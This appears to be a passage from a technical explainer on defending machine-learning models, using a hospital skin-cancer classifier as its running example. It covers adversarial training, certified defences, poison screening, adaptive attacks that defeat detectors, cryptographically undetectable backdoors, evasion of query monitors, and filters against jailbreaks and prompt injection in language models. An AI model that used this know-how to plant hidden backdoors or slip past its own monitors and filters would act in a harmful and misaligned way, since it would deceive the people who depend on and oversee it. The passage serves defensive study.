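Bunzel compared 186 robust models with better baselines. On average, the robust models were 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.9 points less accurate on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, so he also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture. The average gap then fell to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 17.5. He had to substitute a related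 architecture for about half of the models, but all the ImageNet comparisons used the same architecture.

These are averages over models going back to 2018, and newer ones do better. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points of accuracy. Even so, the loss of accuracy can decide whether a defence is worth having. If adversarial training lowered the skin classifier's accuracy by 8.5 points, the hospitals would send out about 8,500 more wrong diagnoses a day to people who have nothing to do with any fraud. Adversarial training can also affect how much a model leaks about its training data.

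### Gradient masking

Some defences score well only because they disrupt the gradient that the attacker's search follows, an effect called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who searches in another way finds them. Gradient masking made many early defences look strong.

One preventive defence, defensive distillation, trains a network on the probabilities that another network gives for each class, instead of on plain labels. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95 percent to under 0.5 percent, and that the gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰. In hindsight, the shrinkage should have been a warning, because a gradient that small gives a search very little to guide it but leaves the boundary between the classes where it was.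 An attacker can instead use the scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities, where the gradient is still usable. Carlini and Wagner later defeated the defence in roughly this way.

The mistake was common. Athalye and colleagues found unusable gradients in seven of the nine defences they tested in 2018. In the early copy of RobustBench, four more published defences, with ordinary accuracies between 89 and 94 percent, had robust accuracies between 0 and 1.35 percent under a standard test suite. These results show that something was badly wrong with the claims of robustness, but not that all four defences masked gradients. The 2017 model kept its robust accuracy of 44 percent under the same suite.

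Croce and colleagues now try to keep out gradient masking by restricting which defences they accept. A defence must have gradients that are generally non-zero, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. The researchers say defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules may occasionally exclude a good defence, but they let one standard attack, AutoAttack, test dozens of models fairly reliably. Croce and colleagues still invite people to submit attacks adapted to particular models, because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness.

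### Purification

Those rules exclude most forms of purification, which cleans every input before the classifier sees it. A common version adds random noise to the photograph, then removes it with a generative model trained to produce realistic images. The noise masks the fraudster's small, precisely chosen changes, and the generative model fills in what a normal photograph would show.

The main advantage is that the hospitals could add this to a finished classifier without retraining it. The danger is that a generative model trained mostly on images of harmless moles might smooth away the irregular border of a melanoma, which is also a fine detail.

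*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) presents a method based on tensor networks, which represent a large array of numbers as a combination of smaller ones. Under AutoAttack, the method beat the next-best one by 1.67 points on CIFAR-100, 1.84 on ImageNet and an average of 0.36 on CIFAR-10. The paper describes the method's highest robust accuracy as generally on par with leading methods that use no extra training data.

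That result is respectable, but the same AutoAttack score is weaker evidence of robustness for purification than for adversarial training. The method attackers use to get around pixel rounding often works against other cleaning steps too, and a standard attack suite may miss this weakness if nobody has adapted it to the particular step.

### Randomised smoothing

Tests like these cannot rule out that a cleverer attack would succeed. Randomised smoothing, a certified defence, can prove mathematically that no attack from a limited set will succeed. Croce and colleagues distrust defences that rely on randomness, but make an exception for those with provable guarantees, such as the guarantees Cohen and colleagues published in 2019.

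The defender builds a smoothed classifier g from an existing classifier f. To classify a photograph x, the program makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, and runs f on each copy. The output of g is the most frequent answer.

Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most frequent class, A, and pB the probability for the runner-up, B. Then g gives the same answer for every altered photograph x + δ whose change has an ℓ₂ norm smaller than

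R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The proof uses the worst classifier f that fits the two probabilities. If an attacker changes the photograph x by δ, with length r = ‖δ‖₂, the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. Only a copy's position along the direction of δ matters, because the scatter in every other direction is the same as before. This position, t, is measured from x and has a standard deviation of σ. The attack moves its average from 0 to r.

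Class A loses most if f answers A only on the copies that lie furthest back, away from where the attacker is heading. These are the copies with t below σΦ⁻¹(pA), since that region had probability pA before the attack. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement is worse.) After the attack, the probability of the region is

Φ((σΦ⁻¹(pA) − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

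Class B gains most in the opposite arrangement, where f answers B on the copies furthest forward. By the same reasoning, the probability of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Because Φ always increases, A is still ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ

Solving this for r gives r < R.

Suppose σ = 0.5, and f calls 90 percent of the noisy copies melanoma and 10 percent harmless. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

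R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

No change with an ℓ₂ norm below 0.64 can alter the diagnosis. A worst-case change with a norm of exactly 0.64 brings both classes to 50 percent.

The certificate does not show whether the diagnosis was right. If f wrongly classifies 90 percent of the noisy copies as harmless, the proof applies equally to the wrong diagnosis. The certificate also does not cover changes larger than R or changes that the ℓ₂ norm measures badly. For example, cropping a photograph or turning it slightly changes many pixel values by a lot, although a person would barely notice.

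A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to each value when the change is spread across the whole image. Changing all d values in an image by the same amount ε produces an ℓ₂ norm of ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the certificate covers such a change only up to about 3/255, well below the 8/255 in the leaderboard tests. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers a change of only about 0.4/255, less than half of one brightness level.

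The defender also has to estimate pA by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies come out as melanoma, the hospitals can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that pA is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of about 1.2. Using 100,000 copies would raise it only to about 1.9. With 100,000 queries a day, even 1,000 copies per query means running the classifier 100 million times a day.

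R grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also hides more of the image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 already hides most of the detail in a photograph. As σ rises, the classifier becomes less certain, which lowers pA, and it makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

### Training many models and taking a vote

The defences described so far address evasion. Wu and colleagues warn in their 2023 survey that adversarial training may do nothing against a backdoor planted through poisoned data. A developer can screen the training data, which is a form of detection, or limit how much any single record influences the model.

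Deep partition aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned record falls in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model's vote. A fixed rule must assign each record to a part based only on that record's content, because otherwise adding one record could move many others to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that models whose data has not changed come out identical.

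If nA models vote for the winner and nB for the runner-up, each vote that moves from one to the other reduces the lead by two. The result is therefore certain to survive m poisoned records as long as

2m < nA − nB

Suppose the hospitals pooled 100,000 photographs and trained 50 models on separate sets of 2,000. For one patient, 36 models vote melanoma and 14 vote harmless, a lead of 22. Ten poisoned photographs could at worst reduce the vote to 26 against 24, which leaves the diagnosis unchanged. An eleventh could produce a tie. The guarantee also covers backdoors, because the same calculation applies to a photograph containing the attacker's blue dot. The limit of ten is for photographs added or removed. Altering a photograph counts as one removal and one addition, because the change could move it from one model's training set to another's, so the same lead protects against only five alterations.

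This protection is narrow in much the same way as smoothing, because each diagnosis has its own certificate. A diagnosis decided by 26 votes to 24 has no guaranteed protection, since one poisoned photograph could change a vote and make a tie. Each model is also trained on only a fiftieth of the data, so it will probably be less accurate than one model trained on everything. Splitting the data into more parts adds votes but makes each model weaker.

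Ten records is also very few if the attacker is one of the hospitals, since a hospital that supplied a tenth of the data could poison 10,000. To deal with this, each hospital could train its own model, and each model could have one vote. If eight of ten models voted melanoma, the diagnosis would survive any two dishonest hospitals, however many photographs they poisoned. The photographs could also stay at the hospitals that hold them. But each model would learn from only one hospital's photographs, and the hospitals joined forces because none had enough alone.

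### Training language models against hostile instructions

Attacks on language models, the programs behind chatbots, hardly resemble altered pixels. A user may disguise a request the developer has forbidden, or a web page may contain text telling the model to ignore its user.

Developers respond with a loop similar to adversarial training. They collect hostile prompts from human testers and from programs that search for them, pair each one with the response they want, and train the model to prefer that response. Then they look for prompts that still work on the new version and repeat the process. Many also train the model to rank its instructions, so that the developer's rules take priority over the user's requests, and both take priority over text the model merely reads.

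Prompts have no equivalent of the perturbation limit used for images. The fraudster may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, but a person writing a prompt may use any words, so there is no agreed set S over which to take the maximum. The search also cannot change a word by a tiny amount along a gradient. A low success rate therefore holds only for the prompts tried.

The effect of adversarial training can be measured more cleanly in models that accept pictures as well as text. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compares three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, an open model of this kind. The original had no adversarial training. When an attacker altered its pictures by up to 4/255, it scored 0 on two image question-answering tests, and 3.1 and 1.0 on two image description tests. In the second version, the image-reading part was adversarially trained on ImageNet at 2/255. The third adds adversarial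 training on a much larger collection from the web, and again when the model learns to follow instructions about pictures, both at 8/255. The paper finds strong benefits from more adversarial training. This is encouraging for defence against attacks through pictures, but it does not measure resistance to hostile text.

Full adversarial training would also be too expensive for most developers, because large models are already very expensive to train and it would increase the cost of each iteration ninefold. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several researchers who doubt that making such models robust is practical, and they see the failure to solve even CIFAR-10 as a reason for concern.

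### Larger changes and other kinds of change

Since adversarial training prepares a model for the changes in S, the fairest test of it is what happens outside that set.

Robust accuracy falls as attackers are allowed to make larger changes to an image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-100 models at four limits on the change to each pixel value. With ten-step adversarial training, robust accuracy was 23.8 percent at 8/255, 15.6 percent at 12/255, 10.9 percent at 16/255 and 4.1 percent at 32/255. A one-step method was within about one percentage point of this at 8/255 but fell to zero at 32/255. An attacker willing to change pixel values by an eighth of the full range, which people would probably notice, therefore defeats either model almost every time.

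A model trained to resist changes within an ℓ∞ limit can be weak against changes that are small in another norm, such as large alterations to a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap between norms of 23.5 percentage points across ten models. This figure warrants some caution because the paper's reference table lists one model at 64.58 percent, while Croce and colleagues list the same model at 60.73 percent.

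In a test with no attacker, Croce and colleagues ran four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog at the highest of five levels. One was an ordinary model, and the other three were adversarially trained, one each by the teams of Engstrom, Rice and Carmon.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy in heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 74.4% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 49.3% | 38.8% |
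| Rice and colleagues | 53.4% | 22.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.5% | 31.1% |

All three robust models did far worse than the ordinary one. Croce and colleagues refer to an explanation based on spatial frequency, which distinguishes fine detail from broad patterns of light and dark. Adversarial changes consist largely of fine detail, so a model that learns to resist them relies more on the broad patterns, which fog washes out.

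Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. Croce and colleagues add that the method helps on average across all the kinds of damage in the CIFAR-10 collection, which also includes noise and blur. One large adversarially trained model scores 82.8 percent there, against 73.5 percent for a smaller ordinary model. On the corresponding ImageNet collection, the only adversarially trained model in their table scores 36.1 percent, slightly below the 39.5 percent of an ordinary one. The hospitals could not tell from robust accuracy alone whether adversarial training would help or hurt their classifier on damaged images, so before adopting it they would have to test it on the blurred, dim and hazy photographs that clinics send.

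## Detection, which judges whether an item is hostile

The best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10 still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images. A defender can try to recognise hostile images and reject them instead of trying to classify them all correctly.

A detector is a statistical test that computes a score for each item and flags the item if the score passes a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of hostile items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Moving the threshold to flag more hostile items also flags more harmless ones. A detector that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate.

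### False alarms at 100,000 queries a day

How far the hospitals can trust an alarm also depends on how rare attacks are. If p is the share of queries that are hostile, and TPR and FPR are the two rates, the share of alarms that are real is

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Suppose a model receives 100,000 queries a day, 10 of them hostile. A detector that catches 95 percent of the hostile queries and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones will raise 9 or 10 real alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

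Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching every attack, which would add at most one real alarm a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. To confirm a rate that low with 95 percent confidence, the hospitals would need to run the detector on some 30,000 harmless photographs without a single alarm.

Whether 1,000 false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. Asking the clinic for a second photograph takes little effort, but having a dermatologist look at each flagged photograph for a minute would take nearly 17 hours a day. The hospitals could also run the detector only where fraud is likely. If all 10 hostile photographs were among 500 that accompany insurance claims, it would raise about 5 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be real.

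### Screening training data

These numbers are more favourable when a defender screens training data. Poisoned records often make up several percent of a class, and discarding a clean photograph does much less harm than refusing a patient.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a method that detects poisoned images from the network's representations of them. An image's representation is the list of numbers that a late layer produces for it, from which the final layer picks a class. In a backdoored network, the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify the trigger's effect on the representation. Poisoned images then end up in a different region from clean images with the same label.

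The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then, for each label, computes the representation R(xᵢ) of every image xᵢ and subtracts the average R̄. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, gives the direction v along which the results vary most. Each image gets the score

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

which is large if the image lies far from the average in that direction. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images that the defender thinks plausible, and trains a new network on the rest.

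The method provably works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, μ_D and μ_W the average representations of the clean and poisoned images, and σ² a ceiling on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues show that the scores separate nearly all the poisoned images from nearly all the clean ones if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If 10 percent of the data is poisoned, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart. If 1 percent is poisoned, they have to be about 24.5σ apart, because a small group has little effect on the direction of greatest variation. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary and the method may work at smaller distances, but small poisonings are harder to find. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of program code that always succeeded with only 1 percent of the data poisoned.

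On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small coloured mark. In one case, 500 such images made the network label 92 percent of marked test images "cat". The screening removed all 500, and the retrained network labelled none of the marked test images "cat". In the worst case in their main results, the screening missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2 to 2.0 percent, close to the 1.2 percent for a network trained only on clean images. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images, so the screening needs the network's learned representation.

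The screening discards many harmless images because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker has chosen, so the algorithm removes images from all ten. With an upper limit of 500 poisoned images, it discards 750 per class, or 7,500 in total, at least 7,000 of them harmless. Accuracy on ordinary images still stayed at 92 to 93 percent. The hospitals might fare worse, because the photographs furthest from the average could include the rarer forms of melanoma, which matter most for training the classifier.

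Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), starts from a similar idea. A network may give the same label to a clean photograph of a melanoma and a photograph of a harmless mole with a blue dot, but use different features to do so. The defender takes the last hidden layer's outputs for all images with one label, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the group with the nearest average. K-means produces two groups even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether the split reveals an attack, for example by comparing the groups' sizes.

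Both methods work only if the poisoned images differ clearly from the clean ones. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), representations of clean and poisoned images do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10. However, Tran and colleagues detected single-pixel triggers on that dataset, so the outcome seems to depend on the details of the attack and the test. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack for which spectral signatures found no poisoned images in most cases.

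Neither method would help much in the hospitals' federated system, where the dishonest hospital would have to screen its own photographs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The hospitals might instead hire a company to train the classifier, then inspect the finished model themselves. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company can defeat such inspections.

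In their definition, the contractor produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, anyone can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test T, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, satisfies

Pr[T flags a backdoored model] − Pr[T flags an honest model] ≈ 0

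In other words, no efficient detector has a true-positive rate noticeably above its false-positive rate, wherever it sets its threshold.

The first construction works on any classifier but is hidden only from inspectors who query the model without looking inside. It uses digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key can produce and anybody can check with a public key. The contractor adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker might treat the least significant digits of some pixel values as a signature on the rest of the photograph. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the diagnosis. An ordinary photograph has practically no chance of carrying a valid signature, so the model passes every accuracy test. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

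An inspector who can read the model's code may well notice a signature checker, but still cannot compute a photograph that triggers it. Seeing some backdoored photographs does not help anyone make another.

The second construction stays hidden from an inspector who has everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers only two narrow classes of model. Both are networks with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and then fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. One class uses a cosine function in the hidden layer (a method called random Fourier features), and the other uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The contractor runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and cheats only in the random draw.

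To tell the doctored draw from an honest one, any method, including spectral methods, would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For the cosine networks, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and the basis of some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the ReLU networks, it is planted clique, which means finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network. The contractor activates this backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains both versions of one photograph can subtract them and recover the key. The signature-based backdoor avoids this weakness.

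Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This holds for a detector that must work against every contractor, but it does not mean that real backdoors usually escape detection. Neither white-box construction covers a modern image classifier, which has many layers and adjusts all of them during training. The researchers call these constructions a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would generally be detectable, given the success of spectral methods. The dishonest hospital is therefore less able to hide a backdoor than a dishonest contractor.

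The result also limits what anyone can certify by inspecting a finished model. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers without adversarial examples. Someone with an undetectable backdoor for that method could produce a classifier that looks just like these, even though every input to it has an adversarial example nearby.

The hospitals have better options than looking for the backdoor. They could supply the random numbers themselves and demand a cryptographic proof that the contractor followed the agreed procedure, although producing the proof takes much more computation than the training. They could also use randomised smoothing, which works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but a contractor who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change. The remaining option is to remove the backdoor without finding it, which is a task for the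 reactive layer.

### Feature squeezing on single photographs

Once the classifier is in use, a detector can examine each incoming photograph. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observed that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs and that attackers can exploit the excess. Their detector uses "squeezers" to make simplified copies of an image. One reduces the number of brightness levels, and others smooth the image by combining each pixel with its neighbours or with similar patches elsewhere.

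The classifier g then assigns probabilities to the classes for the original and for each copy, and the detector adds up the absolute differences:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

The score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the classifier gives melanoma a probability of 95 percent on the original photograph and 90 percent on the squeezed copy. The probability of each of the two classes changes by 0.05, so the score is 0.1. If an altered photograph of a harmless mole gets 90 percent for melanoma before squeezing and 20 percent afterwards, the score is 1.4. The detector takes the highest score among the squeezers and compares it with a threshold, which was 1.14 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Xu and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate below 5 percent and set the threshold using only harmless images, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

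They tested it against up to eleven attacks on each dataset. MNIST, the easiest of the three, consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Successful adversarial images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

At the CIFAR-10 rates, the hospitals would get about 4,900 false alarms and 8 or 9 correct ones a day. A stricter threshold on CIFAR-10 flagged only 1.28 percent of harmless images but caught 62 percent of the successful attacks.

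The detector's success also varied widely by attack, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, it caught nearly all the images from Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which were the strongest of the time, but only 21 percent of those from the fast gradient sign method, an older, simpler attack that takes a single step. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing removes small changes well and that the older attack makes larger ones.

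None of these attackers knew about the detector. Xu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, though only on MNIST. It succeeded for 68 percent of images when the changes were unlimited, often by making the images unrecognisable, but for only 1 percent when each pixel value could change by at most 0.3. However, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger versions of existing attacks easily got past the detector with little visible distortion.

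### Ten detectors under adaptive attack

Feature squeezing was one of many detectors from this period. Researchers had found it hard to classify adversarial images correctly and hoped that spotting them would be easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten proposals from seven papers. Three trained a second network to tell adversarial images from natural ones. Three used principal component analysis, which breaks data into its main directions of variation. Two applied other statistical tests, and two checked whether the answer changed when they blurred the image or switched off random parts of the network.

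They tested each detector against up to three attackers. The first did not know the detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew the method but had to train a copy on different data and hope that inputs that fooled the copy would also fool the original.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse against even the first attacker than their designers had believed they would. The designers had mostly tested with weak attacks. One detector that used a second network recognised simple attacks on CIFAR-10 with 99 percent accuracy, but against a stronger attack it caught 81 percent of the hostile images and flagged 28 percent of the harmless ones.

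The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors. In several cases, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra class, "adversarial", and searched for an image that this function would assign to the class they wanted. An attacker who can change an image without limit always succeeds, so Carlini and Wagner measured how much larger the changes had to be than on an undefended network. Five detectors made no difference, three made a small difference, and two helped only on simple datasets. The figures below are average ℓ₂ changes on MNIST.

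| Detector | Average change needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Extra "adversarial" class (Grosse and colleagues) | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network (Gong and colleagues) | 2.31 |
| Answers with random parts switched off (Feinman and colleagues) | 3.68 |
| Distance from training images (Feinman and colleagues) | 3.81 |

People begin to notice that something is wrong with a digit when the size of the change reaches 3.81. But the detector that produced this figure is useless on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80 percent of the adversarial images as more natural than the originals. Switching off random parts of the network worked best on CIFAR-10 and made the attacker change images about five times as much, although the changes were still invisible.

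That detector also shows how easily a weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. The detector still caught 60 percent of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They found that their loss function was unsuitable, replaced it, and fooled the detector 98 percent of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the defence was fairly robust.

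Another detector distinguished adversarial MNIST digits from natural ones by faint specks that attacks had put in the border, which is almost always black in MNIST. This difference was accidental, since an attacker can leave the border unchanged and CIFAR-10 images have no such border. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property intrinsically separates adversarial images from natural ones.

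One recommendation is that researchers report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. This makes detectors comparable, but for half of the hospitals' alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about a hundred times lower, or 0.01 percent.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to expect failures beyond these ten designs. He proves that anyone who has a detector robust up to a distance ε can build a classifier robust up to ε/2.

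The detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It counts as robust on an image x if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies each altered image within distance ε of x. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. The new classifier first runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector accepts it, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. If the search finds a different image x′, that image is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the label of x′ is correct.

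The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

The classifier is too slow to be practical. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take about nine levels, which gives roughly 10²⁹³¹ images to search. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data has limited robust classification more than computing power has. A claim about a detector is therefore suspicious if it implies a slow classifier far better than any known one.

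He applied this check to 14 published detectors, estimating each one's robust accuracy by subtracting its rates of false positives, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100 percent. The results for twelve of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best of the time. One detector's claimed robust accuracy was 75 percent at an ℓ₂ distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, while the best classifier reached only 30 percent at half that distance. None of the twelve papers mentioned that its results implied a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers had already broken several of the detectors.

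The check is easy to repeat with newer numbers. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent at 8/255, so a claim that a new detector reaches 90 percent at 16/255 should be doubted as much as a claim that a classifier reaches 90 percent at 8/255.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a slow detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 gets a different label, so its accuracy on ordinary images drops to the classifier's robust accuracy. Results for certified defences fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier he considered reached 39 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37 percent at 8/255.

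So a detector may cover changes about twice as large as a classifier does, which is some advantage. The theorem doesn't prove that the twelve claims were false, since slow computation might improve robustness in some way nobody has found. The theorem also applies only to detectors that judge one image at a time, and it requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for adversarial patches (stickers that cover part of an image) does not.

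### Watching sequences of queries

An attacker without the model's parameters usually has to send many queries, and the sequence can reveal an attack even when no single photograph does. Xu and colleagues point out that defenders gain a lot if they can detect the failed attempts during an attacker's search, not only the final success.

In their own tests on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing flagged 22 percent of failed adversarial images and 5 percent of harmless ones. At those rates, an honest clinic would set off about 10 alarms over 200 queries, and an attacker about 44. If the hospitals suspended accounts after 25 alarms, they would catch nearly every such attacker and hardly ever suspend an honest clinic. However, the 22 percent figure is based on few images, because most of the attacks succeeded. The estimate also assumes that false alarms strike clinics at random, but a clinic with a poor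 camera could set off many in a row.

Other monitors compare the queries with one another. A fraudster who estimates the gradient by trial and error sends hundreds of nearly identical versions of one photograph. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a monitor that converts each query into a short list of numbers designed to stay almost the same when the image changes slightly. The monitor stores these lists and flags the account if the average distance between a new list and its nearest earlier ones is too small.

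The spacing between queries can reveal model extraction. A rival with few real photographs may try to copy a model by generating artificial ones, altering existing images in regular steps. Juuti and colleagues designed a monitor called PRADA that records how far each query lies from the closest earlier query by the same customer. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary customers but not for artificially spaced queries, so PRADA raises an alarm when the distribution departs too far from that curve.

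Honest clinics also send near-duplicates, for instance three pictures of one mole or the same mole every six months, so the threshold cannot be too strict. Attackers can evade monitoring by spreading their queries over many accounts. The hospitals must then compare all customers' photographs and keep them for longer, which reduces patients' privacy. A rival with plenty of real skin photographs doesn't need to generate artificial ones, so its queries look like those of a busy clinic. A fraudster who already has a copy of the model can run the whole search on it and send the hospitals one finished photograph. Monitoring is therefore most useful against attackers who depend on the interface for a long search.

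### Filters on language models

Developers of language models use detectors at two points. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer, often while the model is generating it, and can cut the answer off.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate training examples from the list, and trained two filters on them. In a test with 10,000 synthetic hostile prompts, 86 percent succeeded against the unfiltered model and 4.4 percent against the filtered one. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7 percent.

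An increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means 3,800 extra refusals per million ordinary conversations. If a hundred of the million were real attempts to get forbidden material, the great majority of refusals would still affect harmless users, just as most of the hospitals' alarms would be false.

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer system refused only 0.05 percent of production traffic and needed about one fortieth of the computation of a single large filter that reads each prompt together with its answer. The system runs a first check that needs little computation on all traffic, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that needs more. Because hostile prompts are rare, the second check seldom runs.

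Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, from 2025, is a pair of small filters that look for attempts to override a model's instructions. Meta reports their detection rates alongside a false-positive rate, as Carlini and Wagner asked. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the larger filter caught 97.5 percent of English attacks. The smaller one caught 88.7 percent in about a fifth of the time. A service that refused every flagged prompt at that setting would turn away 10,000 of every million harmless prompts, so it would probably need a stricter threshold, which would catch fewer attacks.

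The developers chose the prompts behind all these figures. The catch rates are therefore less comparable to a robust accuracy than to the rates of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined, measured before anyone had attacked those detectors with full knowledge of them. In February 2025, however, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a version of its filters, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the test.

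## Reactive defences, which trace and repair after an attack

Some attacks get past prevention and detection, and they go on working until somebody notices and repairs the system. Suppose the dishonest hospital's backdoor is in the finished classifier, and fraudsters are using the blue dot to obtain 40 false melanoma diagnoses a day. A simple estimate of the harm is

harm = successful attacks per day × (days to notice + days to repair)

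If the hospitals take 5 days to notice and 2 to repair, the harm is 40 × (5 + 2) = 280 false diagnoses, 200 of them before anyone knows about the problem. The response then has six steps:

1. Contain the attack, for example by switching the classifier off or going back to an earlier version.
2. Trace the false diagnoses to the photographs or updates that caused them.
3. Remove the cause, which means deleting the poisoned photographs and shutting out the hospital that supplied them.
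4. Repair the model, which still carries the influence of the deleted photographs.
5. Check that the backdoor no longer works and that ordinary diagnoses are as good as before.
6. Redeploy the classifier and watch for the attack to return.

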